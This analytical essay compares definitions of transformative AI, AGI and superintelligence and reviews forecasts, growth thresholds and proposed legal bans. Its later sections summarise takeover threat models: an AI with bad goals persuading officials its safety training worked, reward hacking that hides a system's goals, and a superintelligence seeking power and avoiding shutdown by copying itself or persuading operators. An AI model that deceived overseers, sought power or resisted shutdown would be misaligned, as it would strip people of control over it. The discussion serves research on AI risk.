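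One response is to combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examines the judgments involved in turning individual replies into a single curve. Giving the questions about tasks and occupations equal weight produces a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This is a fair way to avoid picking the more convenient question, but it does not explain the disagreement. Either the two questions describe the same event and many of the answers are wrong, or they describe different events and the combined curve forecasts neither.

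The 2023 figures are the latest published. Grace ran another round in 2024 and promised the results "soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The dates may be too late for reasons unrelated to wording. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that AI experts had underestimated its pace. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated it even more.

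### A more detailed milestone

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows how much detail forecasters now put into such a test. Its milestone for AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by the standards of 2025, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
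- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The milestone leaves out plumbing and surgery, and it allows AI to cost more than a person. But it is stricter than Gruetzemacher's survey in that average performance is not enough. The forecast is about when more than half of the institute's panel will agree that such a system exists. This rule settles disputes and makes the test easy to score, but it adds the time experts take to change their minds.

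The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, experts gave a median date of 2050 and superforecasters 2047. People often quote such dates without the condition. Multiplying the experts' 80% by the 50% implied by a median date gives only about a 40% chance by 2050.

The same survey asked the panel to forecast AI's effect on society by 2040, using a ten-level scale on which electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 9 or 10. The median answers used above imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The comparison is rough because one figure is an average and the other comes from medians, but it fits Karnofsky's expectation that AI could transform the world before it can do everything. Using the AGI date as the date of transformation would therefore probably give too late a forecast.

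### From automated research to fast growth

Karnofsky's later proposal, PASTA, does not require AI to automate all work. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes, defines it as AI that takes over essentially all the human work needed to speed up progress in science and technology. He argues that such systems would make productivity explode and bring about an unfamiliar future. In *The Most Important Century*, also on Cold Takes, he gave transformative AI a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

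PASTA is a test of ability, so the argument needs a further step from automated research to rapid growth, usually a feedback loop. At present, new ideas make the economy richer, but a richer economy does not automatically have many more researchers, because people take decades to raise and train. If AI did the research, a richer economy could buy more computers, which would do more research and make the economy richer still. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews economists' models of this loop. In some models that automate both production and research, the growth rate keeps rising. In the simplest version of such growth, each doubling of output takes half as long as the last, so a doubling in 24 years is followed by doublings in 12, 6 and 3.

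The main objection is that research involves more than thinking. In Agrawal and colleagues' collection, Ben Jones argues that physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption would limit innovation even if intelligence were unlimited. If a new drug takes ten years, five for thinking and five for trials, an AI that did all the thinking instantly would only halve the time. Any further gain would require shorter trials, and a tenfold gain would require cutting them to one year.

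Jones concludes that the range of research tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does a few of them. His objection only partly applies to Karnofsky's PASTA, which covers every human activity that research needs, including running the experiments. But experiments would still have to wait for cells to grow, and a regulator may still require a five-year trial. Karnofsky acknowledges that he could have said more about how complete the automation has to be.

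AI researchers are divided on whether the loop would work. Grace and colleagues presented survey respondents with the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought the argument about as likely as not to be broadly correct. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems, ran a small pilot survey to find where experts disagree about whether automated AI research would transform the economy.

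Karger and colleagues asked economists how advances in AI's abilities would affect growth. In their "rapid" scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, as cheaply and reliably as people do them today, and autonomous AI researchers finish years of work in months or days. Economists who assumed this scenario forecast American GDP growth of only about 3.5% a year by 2050, compared with 2.5% in the median forecast that did not assume it. At 3.5%, output takes 20 years to double. So a system could come close to passing the tests for labour and science while growth stayed far below Cotra's threshold.

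The economists could still expect such AI to pass Cotra's test, which assumes no delays in adoption from regulation, social norms or practical difficulties. They were predicting what would actually happen, and their instructions reminded them that these delays could occur. The forecasts do show that knowing what AI can do leaves more uncertainty about its economic effects than one might think. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they held different beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI, and less because they differed on how soon it will arrive.

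### How a strict definition produces a low forecast

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), gives one of the lowest forecasts from people who take the technology seriously. One of the two directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and the other was an engineer at OpenAI. They wrote it for an Open Philanthropy contest, which described AGI as something like AI that can be quickly and affordably trained to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks "at roughly human cost or less". They took this to mean that by 2043 AI systems must be doing most human work for under $25 an hour, and that companies must already have deployed them at scale.

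Many impressive achievements would fall short of this. Vehicles that automated every driving job would not be enough, and neither would a superhuman AGI that was too expensive. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders then listed ten things that all had to happen, and estimated the chance of each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

- Developers invent the necessary algorithms (60%).
- They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans do (40%).
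- The cost of running AGI falls below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person (16%).
- Companies invent cheap, capable robots and build them in large numbers (60%).
- Companies massively expand the production of chips and electricity (46%).
- Progress escapes derailment by regulation (70%), delay caused by AI itself (90%), war (70%), pandemics (90%) and severe depressions (95%).

Multiplying the ten figures gives 0.4%. Three of them, for cost, robots and production, are included largely because the definition requires cheap labour of every kind on a huge scale. Without those three, the product is 9%. This is only a rough check, since each estimate depends on the ones before it, but it suggests that the definition accounts for most of the gap between 0.4% and the contest judges' estimates, which ranged from about 10% to 45%.

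The definition cannot account for the whole difference, because the judges used the contest's wording too. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a method which multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but reply that they looked for alternative routes to AGI and adjusted each estimate for the success of the earlier steps. For example, they assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's world does. Even so, someone more optimistic about chips and robots could accept their definition and get a much higher number.

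The strict reading also limits what can be concluded about danger from the forecast. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders distinguish a catastrophe that AI causes by doing large amounts of ordinary work from one it causes by a single exceptional feat, such as designing a lethal virus. They accept that the price of AI labour is irrelevant to a feat that has to succeed only once, and they took the contest to be about large amounts of work. Their figure of under 1% is therefore no reassurance about a system that is too expensive to replace office workers but able to design a pathogen.

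### The tests and their thresholds

| Test | What it counts | Where the line lies | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's growth test | World output | Growth of 20 to 30% a year, ten times today's rate | People use the software wherever that would be profitable |
| Productivity test of Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Growth of total factor productivity | At least three to five times historical averages | The statistics capture AI's effects |
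| "Country of geniuses" in Agrawal and colleagues | Ability, speed and number of systems | Millions of systems at or above the level of the brightest people in virtually all cognitive domains | Nothing about economic effects |
| Survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Distinct tasks that people did for pay in 2018 | 50%, with further questions at 90% and 99% | Typical human performance is enough, at any cost |
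| HLMI in Grace and colleagues | Tasks | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | Feasibility is enough, and science continues without major disruption |
| Full automation of labour in Grace and colleagues | Occupations | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | Feasibility is enough |
| AGI milestone of the Forecasting Research Institute | Non-physical work | Better than a 90th-percentile professional on 90% of tasks in every such occupation, at up to five times the human cost | A majority of the panel will recognise it |
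| PASTA in Cold Takes | Human activities needed to speed up science and technology | Essentially all of them | Automated research leads to explosive productivity |
| Transformative AGI in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Economically and strategically valuable tasks, including physical ones | Nearly all of them, for under $25 an hour | Companies have already deployed the systems at scale |

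## Objections to defining AI by its effects

All of these tests follow from a decision to define advanced AI by what it does to the world. Pieced together from Karnofsky's posts and from the advantages that Maas lists in his review for the Institute for Law & AI, the case for that decision has four premises:

- AI matters because of its effects on people's lives, whatever its design or inner workings.
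- Past upheavals provide a usable yardstick, so observers can tell whether a change is large enough and whether AI brought it about.
- The effects come early enough that people who forecast them know how long they have to prepare.
- "Transformative" means the same thing to everyone who uses the word, including lawmakers.

Critics have mostly not disputed that AI's effects are important. Maas argues that effect-based terms let people avoid disputes over which engineering route will lead to advanced AI, or whether a single system will ever take some particular form. But one term then covers outcomes with very different causes. A police state that relies on automated surveillance and an economic boom driven by automated laboratories could both count as transformative. Forecasters therefore have no single quantity to follow, whereas those forecasting AGI can at least look at how well AI systems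 perform.

Karnofsky accepts that no measure of "transformativeness" rises a little every year. In a 2021 series of posts on forecasting, he compared the problem to heating water. Water doesn't bubble at 70 degrees Fahrenheit or at 150, but anyone who watches the thermometer and knows that water boils at 212 can predict that it will boil. He hoped to forecast AI in the same way, from underlying trends such as the size and cost of models. This is a fair defence of forecasting a change before its effects appear, but nobody knows what level those trends must reach for AI to become transformative.

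### Has software already qualified?

In the same series, Karnofsky loosely described transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, and used the Industrial Revolution as a more precise benchmark. One reader objected that ordinary software might already meet that standard. The world economy grew almost threefold between 1760 and 1840, a common dating of the Industrial Revolution, and about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. The later period also saw the fall of the Soviet Union, the rise of China and the founding of the United Nations and the European Union. Software contributed to the later growth, which passed a threefold benchmark long ago.

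A good reply comes from the reader's own figures. The economy more than tripled between 1940 and 1965, when computers were still rare, growing by about 4.5% a year or more. It then grew roughly tenfold over the 55 years to 2020, or about 4.3% a year. Cotra's test requires growth to accelerate, but it did not accelerate as software spread. The choice of dates also understates the effect of the Industrial Revolution, because most of the rise in world output per person that Muehlhauser charted came after 1840.

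But this reply replaces Karnofsky's wording with Cotra's. Someone who compares the two periods by total growth, or by how much daily life changed, can still say that software qualifies. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that debates over whether AGI will be transformative are largely philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, and much less about the technology itself. That describes the dispute over 1760 and 1940 well, since both sides can accept the same figures, but it fits other disputes less well. For example, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave AI labour a 16% chance of becoming cheap enough by 2043, and most people who reject that number will do so because of their beliefs about chips and algorithms.

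A numerical threshold leaves less room for argument, but measured economic growth depends on which prices are used. Suppose an economy spends 1% of its money on tax advice, and AI then cuts the price to a hundredth, so that people buy a hundred times as much. Output has almost doubled at the old prices but risen by only 1% at the new ones. If the change takes ten years and statisticians update their prices every year, they will record a total gain of about 5%. All three calculations are correct, so a forecaster who expects AI to make many services nearly free should say which prices they use to measure growth.

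PASTA has a similar gap, because its definition does not specify how much faster science must advance. A scientist from 1900 might think that machines already do most of the calculating, drawing and simulating in research. The remaining work could be automated at the same steady pace, with growth staying much as it is today. Karnofsky answered that at some degree of automation science would move dramatically faster than ever before, though he granted that his posts had not tightly proved this.

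### When growth has many causes

Even if everyone agreed that a transition had happened, they might disagree over whether AI "precipitated" it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found this part of the definition unclear in 2019. Suppose world growth rises from 3% to 30% once capable AI, cheap fusion power and good robots are all in place, but would have stayed at 3% if any one of them were missing. If a cause is anything the result could not have happened without, then AI, fusion and robots each caused all 27 extra percentage points, which adds up to 81. If a cause has to be the main driver, the rise in growth may not have one.

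Software could also be essential to a tenfold acceleration while its share of the economy stays the same. It is unclear whether that would count under Cotra's wording, which refers to software that "causes" the acceleration.

Historians can call the Industrial Revolution the largest change in centuries without dividing the credit among coal, steam and institutions. Similarly, a funder deciding whether AI deserves attention needs to know only whether the transition would happen without it. But if any technology the transition depends on counts as transformative, then so does electricity, which AI needs to run, and so does all the ordinary software that came before. The definition therefore needs an extra condition, such as that existing technology would not have been enough, and someone then has to judge how history would have gone without the newer systems.

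Karnofsky accepted most of the charge that the term "transformative AI" is vague. He agreed that it is not defined well enough for professional forecasters to use. He kept it because it refers to something important that he had not seen anyone express better, and because he thought most people could get a good idea of what he meant. His critic replied that if the concept is too vague for forecasts that anyone can score, it is odd to forecast a single year for it, or to claim that it has a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

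The critic is right about dated forecasts, but a more precise definition has a drawback too. A forecaster could ask when AI will be able to replace 99% of today's fully remote jobs, which is much easier to check. But anyone who wants to know how long there is to make AI safe would then also have to forecast how that milestone relates to the deadline. That second forecast would bring back the uncertainty that the sharper definition removed.

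### The point of no return

*Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), which Daniel Kokotajlo wrote while at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, argues that forecasters who watch economic growth may be timing the wrong event. In his view, the date that matters is the point of no return, after which people can no longer do much to prevent a catastrophe. It could come years before growth picks up.

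His reasoning starts from the fact that growth is a late result of progress in AI. The economy speeds up some time after AI gains the abilities that businesses need. People lose control some time after AI gains whatever abilities that takes. Anyone who expects these events to coincide has to show both that the abilities are closely related and that the delays are similar. Kokotajlo sees little reason to expect either, and sketches several ways in which control could go first:

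- An AI system that costs a million dollars a day could be the power behind a political faction, though it would be far too expensive to do ordinary jobs.
- A system with bad goals might need only to convince officials that its faulty safety training had worked. Many respected people would probably be telling them so already.
- A company or government that dismisses the risks could use AI tools, with no goals of their own, to win the argument against its critics.
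- Persuasion tools could damage public reasoning so badly that people can no longer solve the problems AI poses.
- Rival superpowers could keep their best AI secret, so that it never reaches the wider economy.
- Someone could use AI to cause a catastrophe outright, which may be easier than speeding up the whole world economy.

The economy may take years to respond to advanced AI because companies have to design and test new products, then build factories to make them. Political and military change can happen faster. Kokotajlo gives the example of Cortés, who conquered Mexico in two years.

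A catastrophe could also happen without an economic boom at any stage. If the world economy grew by only 1% a year for 150 years, it would become about 4.4 times as large. Over that time, AI could take over most decisions or permanently fix one set of values in place, without growth ever coming near Cotra's threshold.

Kokotajlo cites European colonial expansion as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not take off until around 1850. He thinks it was already clear by 1700 which part of the world would dominate, and that others could do little to change it. A reader of the essay, titled *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* on another forum, used population figures to challenge the dates. The world's population grew by 0.18% a year in the period up to 1700, twice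 the earlier rate, so an acceleration was arguably under way. Kokotajlo conceded that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, but thought most of his points still held. The precedent is weak support in any case, because it is a single example and he calls it far from a perfect analogue.

One reply from defenders of growth is that it is concrete and easy to measure, and an imperfect measure is better than none. Kokotajlo would rather have a vague definition of the right thing than a precise definition of the wrong one, although he agreed that the market value of leading AI companies could be a significantly better indicator than growth.

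The other reply is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be disastrous, so some economic effect should appear before a disaster. Kokotajlo answers that if growth speeds up only once AI has automated, say, 30% of human tasks, those tasks might well include enough to cause a disaster. In a later comment on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he reported that the AI researcher Paul Christiano still expected growth to speed up first, because he thought companies would develop AI products much faster than past products and so could deploy each generation widely before a substantially better one existed.

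Even if Christiano is right about the order of events, economic growth is still a poor guide to when the point of no return will come. Kokotajlo claims that growth is only loosely connected to the point of no return, and that the point of no return will probably come first. The first claim is well supported, because it needs only a few plausible scenarios in which the two happen at quite different times. The second depends on how fast companies deploy AI, and in 2020 neither Kokotajlo nor Christiano had much data on that.

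### Does Cotra's proviso help?

Kokotajlo quotes Cotra's definition, including its assumption that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable. That assumption answers part of his objection, because a system could then meet the definition on the day it was finished, years before its effects appeared in the growth figures.

It also deals with the objection in *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* that governments may keep very powerful AI tools out of sectors such as housing and medicine, and so prevent them from making everybody rich.

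The assumption helps less when the dangerous ability has little economic value:

| How people could lose control before growth rises | Would the AI pass Cotra's test? |
|---|---|
| Superpowers keep productive AI secret | Yes, because the test assumes wide use |
| Companies need years to deploy productive AI | Yes, if the test also ignores the time needed to build factories |
| AI improves so quickly that it goes from useless to supreme | Yes, but perhaps only just before the point of no return |
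| One very expensive system gains political influence | No, because few employers could use it at a profit |
| Persuasion tools ruin public debate | Probably not, because selling persuasion would not raise growth tenfold |
| Someone uses a specialised tool to make a weapon | No, because the tool has few other uses |

Definitions based on economic effects can exclude powerful AI systems that are expensive to run. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. It is poor at handling objects, but better than people at science and at predicting human behaviour, and it is clever enough to neutralise its opponents. It fails Cotra's test because hardly any business would use it at that price. It also fails the Forecasting Research Institute's milestone, which allows AI to cost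 at most five times as much as human labour.

The proviso also weakens the reply that growth is at least easy to measure. National accounts cannot record hypothetical growth, so the proviso makes the test a better guide to what AI could do but removes the advantage of using growth.

### What people now mean by "transformative"

Open Philanthropy found that most newcomers misread its definition, and people have since applied the word "transformative" to much smaller changes. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* describes meanings ranging from modest reorganisations of industry, including effects that AI already has, to Karnofsky's transition. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes electricity and the internet as both "transformative" and "normal". On Muehlhauser's chart, neither comes close to the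 scale of change that Open Philanthropy meant.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they expect people and organisations to adapt slowly, and think this will set the pace of change. They call the view that superintelligence will overcome these obstacles "technological determinism", and associate it with predictions of a century's progress in a few years. So they agree that AI is transformative but doubt the kind of sudden acceleration that Cotra's test describes. A survey that asked experts whether AI will be "transformative" could group them with people they are arguing against.

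Terms that aren't based on effects drift too, since people also dispute whether AGI has already arrived. But a word for the size of an effect may be especially easy to stretch, which matters in law. Maas points out that courts in many jurisdictions read a statute's terms by their ordinary meaning. A law on "transformative AI" might therefore apply to any system that changes an industry, whatever the experts who proposed it had in mind. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's "radically transformative AI" would help as long as people reserve "radically" for the largest changes.

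### Banning AI by its outcome

Defining AI by its effects is a more serious problem in proposals to ban AGI. Katalina Hernández, a lawyer who works on AI safety, noticed that many of these proposals define what they ban as whatever AI companies might develop that could lead to human extinction. In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* (2025), she objects that such a rule cannot apply until the harm has happened, when nobody would be left to enforce it.

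As she states it, the objection goes a little too far. By its wording, a rule against AI that *could* cause extinction applies as soon as the possibility exists. But a regulator would struggle to convince a court that a particular system has this potential, because the company would have strong reasons to deny it and there would be no past case to compare it with. The label "transformative" raises the same difficulty because, as Maas notes, people may be able to apply it only after companies have deployed the AI throughout the economy. A regulator who acts earlier, based on a prediction, will have trouble defending the decision.

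Hernández wants the law to target the conditions that make a catastrophe possible. Many laws already work this way. European data protection law lets regulators fine a company for inadequate security even if nobody has broken in, and American export law penalises anyone who supplies restricted software without a licence, whatever their intentions. For AI, she suggests, only as illustrations, thresholds for a system's ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically.

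Her model is nuclear arms control, which uses a zero-yield limit on tests, thresholds of 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and a threshold for missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Officials can write down measurable warning signs, as these numbers show, but the numbers are less like bans than she implies. The plutonium and uranium quantities are guides for international inspectors, and the missile figures come from a voluntary agreement on exports. The numbers also rest on known physics, whereas nobody can yet measure how much deception makes an AI system dangerous.

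The law often works with vague terms, and the writer TsviBT, in *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, wondered whether a fuzzy definition of AGI would be much of a problem. Hernández replies that society can absorb a court's mistake over whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but not a mistake over AI that could end civilisation. She also expects a ban to follow the model of the EU's AI Act, which fines companies for putting certain systems on the market but lets them build the same systems internally. Companies would then treat the ban as they treat tax rules, obeying the letter of the law while avoiding perhaps 80% of what legislators intended.

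That is a strong argument against fines as the only penalty, but a weaker one against vague standards, because precise limits encourage the same behaviour. Tax law is full of exact figures, and makers of computer clusters in the 1990s got round an exact speed limit. One of her own examples also depends on a vague standard, since European law requires security "appropriate" to the risk and leaves regulators to decide what that means.

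A ban can also state the outcome as its purpose and use narrower terms in its operative clauses. The American assault weapons ban of 1994 had a broad popular name, but its text restricted magazines that hold more than ten rounds. Campaigners for an AGI ban could talk about extinction while legislators write rules about abilities. Someone still has to choose those abilities, and Hernández warns that if people who study the risk do not, policymakers will probably fall back on limits on computing power.

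### Where the tests give different verdicts

The tests can give different results even when everyone accepts the same facts. In a hypothetical economy, a theorem prover has settled several famous conjectures, and AI agents complete half of the research tasks that a technology company gives them. Employers are hiring fewer young people for the jobs most exposed to AI, though total employment has held steady. Building data centres has added 1% to GDP, but productivity growth has barely changed.

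The prover fails the science test however good its proofs are, because it runs no experiments. Proofs are also unusually easy to check, and Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers, so real agents do not seem to amount to PASTA either. The prover may well already be transforming mathematics by Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's lowest standard, which is practically irreversible change in one domain.

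The company's agents are far from doing every task better than a person, so they fail the tests for high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour.

The agents' success rate does not establish whether they meet Gruetzemacher's threshold of half of all paid tasks. It measures success on work that researchers chose to give them, in one company and one field, while the threshold concerns the share of different tasks that AI can do as well as a typical person. An AI that succeeds half the time at every kind of task might not match a typical person at any of them, but it would meet the threshold if it always succeeded at half of the kinds.

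Employment figures are also inconclusive about whether AI is already transformative, because most of the labour tests concern what AI could do, and employers can be slow to use it. Steady total employment is some evidence that AI has not met any definition that requires companies to have already replaced human labour on a large scale, but displaced workers may have moved to other tasks.

An economy growing by 20% a year would add 1% in about 20 days. The gain here comes from spending on AI, so it is weak evidence of what the systems can do. AI also falls short of the threshold set by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, because productivity growth has barely changed.

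| Test | Evidence in the imagined economy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's growth test | 1% added to GDP in total, through construction | No sign of a pass, but Cotra's proviso leaves room for dispute |
| Three to five times the usual productivity growth | Barely any change | Not met |
| Every task or every occupation | Agents fail at half of the research tasks they receive | Not met |
| Half of the paid tasks of 2018 | No direct count | Undecided |
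| PASTA | Proofs of famous conjectures, but no experiments | Not met |
| Lasting change in one domain | The same proofs | Probably met in mathematics |

Defenders of effect-based definitions can point out that the imagined economy does not clearly pass the tests meant to capture a change as large as the Industrial Revolution. They can also explain its low growth. The IMF (2025) notes that general-purpose technologies bring economic gains only after broad reorganisation of the economy, and that the gains from the first Industrial Revolution were not immediate either. Steam power required moving workers into factories, and electricity required rebuilding production lines. On this view, the imagined economy could be in the early years of a transition, and its low growth is no reason to expect a small eventual effect.

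Critics can reply that the growth threshold is too high to be informative. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* points out that steam engines, electricity and computers all changed the world, yet trend growth in output per person in the leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year. A 20% threshold would have excluded all three. Defenders intended this, since they want to single out something larger than electricity. But the IMF's point about delay also makes it hard to disprove the claim that AI is transformative. If fast growth would confirm the claim and slow growth would show only that it is early, then national accounts cannot count against the claim for at least several decades.

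The research agents give critics a more specific argument. Suppose the agents' success rate had doubled within a year, while GDP rose only because of construction. Anyone worried about AI that automates AI research would learn much more from the success rate than from GDP. Kokotajlo has this kind of gap in mind when he argues that AI's abilities can advance well before economic growth rises. The gap would not show that the point of no return comes before growth rises. Christiano could still hope that companies would deploy the next generation of systems quickly enough for economic changes to serve as a warning.

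## Superintelligence and its critics

If an AI system's abilities can develop years before they affect the economy, one remedy is to define dangerous AI by ability alone. Superintelligence is the oldest such concept. Its definition leaves out growth and employment and compares machine thinking directly with human thinking.

### From Good to Bostrom

The British statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of superintelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people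 ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's definition is stricter than his argument requires. A machine that surpassed everyone at everything except writing poems would not be ultraintelligent, but it could still start an intelligence explosion, and so could a machine that was skilled only at designing machines.

Bostrom loosened the definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), where he described a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Those fields included social skills and general wisdom as well as creativity in science. He left open how people might build such an intellect and whether it would be conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do worse than a single brain at many things; nobody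 can hold a conversation with the scientific community, for example.

His book *Superintelligence* (2014) has the definition that most people now use, under which a superintelligence is an intellect that thinks far better than humans do in "virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom distinguished three forms:

- A *speed* superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom imagines an emulated brain running 10,000 times faster than a biological one, which could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that speed amount to about four and a half years of thought.
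- A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains.
- A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. The model is the human advantage over other animals, which does not come from faster brains or greater numbers.

The collective form fits poorly with the 1998 definition, which excluded groups. Its baseline also changes over time because it is defined relative to "current" systems, and Bostrom remarks that humanity today approaches superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene. It is also the hardest form for an inspector to detect. A million well-organised copies of an AI system might qualify even if each copy was no better than a competent person, so tests on one copy would find nothing superhuman. Amodei's "country of geniuses" combines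 all three forms, because its members are numerous, fast and at least as able as the brightest people.

### The argument from superintelligence to catastrophe

The concept became influential because of an argument that Bostrom's book made famous. In outline, it has five premises:

1. Developers will eventually build a superintelligence.
2. Its goals may differ from the ones its developers wanted, because almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence and training is an unreliable way to instil a particular one.
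3. Whatever its goals are, it could achieve them better with more power and resources, and only if it continued to exist.
4. If it sought power against people's wishes, they could not stop it.
5. A world that it controlled would probably contain little of what people value, and perhaps no people.

If all five are true, building a superintelligence carries a serious risk of catastrophe.

The way developers train AI partly supports the second premise. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that developers reward behaviour that stands in for what they want, and that capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Rewards also shape a system's behaviour without revealing its goals, because many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training and different behaviour afterwards.

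The third premise does not require a superintelligence to be malicious. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam. A superintelligence might similarly harm people by using resources they need.

The argument depends on the system being superintelligent mainly in its fourth premise. People might be able to stop a weaker system with bad goals by switching it off. Rendall and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could copy itself across the internet or persuade its operators to leave it running, and they compare humans controlling it to gorillas controlling humans. The analogy makes the premise plausible, but it doesn't address how long a takeover would take or whether people could limit the system's access to the world beforehand.

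*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) questions what Bostrom called a fast takeoff, a leap to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days, and the idea that catastrophe could follow almost as quickly. In Luuk's analysis, such a catastrophe requires five conditions, only the first of which is about intelligence itself. A superintelligent agent must exist, and it must already have the critical knowledge or acquire it quickly. It must then quickly turn that knowledge into control, meaning actions it has the permission, tools and access to carry out. Knowledge and control must together be enough to cause a catastrophe, and the agent must misuse them quickly.

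Luuk models intelligence as the probability *b* that an agent picks the best available hypothesis to test. Otherwise the agent picks at random from hypotheses of which a fraction *r* are productive, so its chance of a productive pick is *b* + (1 − *b*)*r*. If one hypothesis in ten is productive, an agent with *b* = 0.9 picks well 91% of the time and an agent with *b* = 0.1 picks well 19% of the time. The first agent progresses about 4.8 times faster. Its advantage can never exceed ninefold (0.9/0.1), however rare productive hypotheses become. Each test also takes equally long for both agents. In Luuk's simulations, even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in a laboratory, compared with 9.4 when tests were a hundred times faster, as in software.

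The ceiling in Luuk's model follows from the assumption that intelligence affects only which hypothesis an agent tests. But a brilliant scientist may also invent a quicker test or design one experiment that settles ten questions. Luuk accepts that his bottleneck is weak in purely digital domains, such as breaking into computers, and where a system capable of causing a catastrophe already exists behind a narrow barrier. By "slow" he means months to years. His model therefore gives good reason to doubt that superintelligence would bring catastrophe within days, but much less reason to doubt that people would eventually lose.

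### Whether "greater" intelligence means anything

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. A calculator is better than a person at arithmetic, a squirrel may be better at remembering where it buried its food, and no common scale ranks all three.

Carlsmith answers that a mansion can still be better than a shack, even though houses vary in size, warmth, plumbing, light and much else. People can rank the two without a formula that combines these qualities.

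Both sides are right, but about different comparisons. If two systems differ on ten independent abilities, and each system is equally likely to be ahead on any of them, the chance that one is ahead on all ten is 2 in 1,024, or about 0.2%. So when two systems are roughly equal, there will usually be no fact about which is smarter overall. But Bostrom's definition describes a system that is far ahead in almost every area, which people can recognise without a single scale of intelligence.

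Carlsmith's answer leaves two difficulties. First, people can rank a mansion above a shack and still be unable to rank two mansions, so "superintelligent" may be meaningful even if "twice as superintelligent" is not. This is a problem for anyone who wants to limit how far AI may exceed people. Second, "virtually all domains" depends on how someone counts domains. If mathematics counts as a thousand specialities and childcare as one, a theorem prover with superhuman ability in mathematics outperforms humans in most domains. The phrase "of interest" is presumably meant to prevent this, but people would still have to agree on which domains are of interest.

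### Sufficient but not necessary

Andrew Critch and David Krueger make a different complaint in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). They accept that superintelligence may be sufficient for a catastrophe but say it isn't necessary, so they consider it a poor place to start. Their own concept, prepotent AI, sets no requirement for intelligence.

The specialised tool for designing pathogens illustrates the problem because it could contribute to a catastrophe without having general abilities. Luuk's account also supports Critch and Krueger, since he argues that a system with enough authority can do great damage with little intelligence or understanding. For example, an automated system with the power to launch missiles could do such damage simply by malfunctioning.

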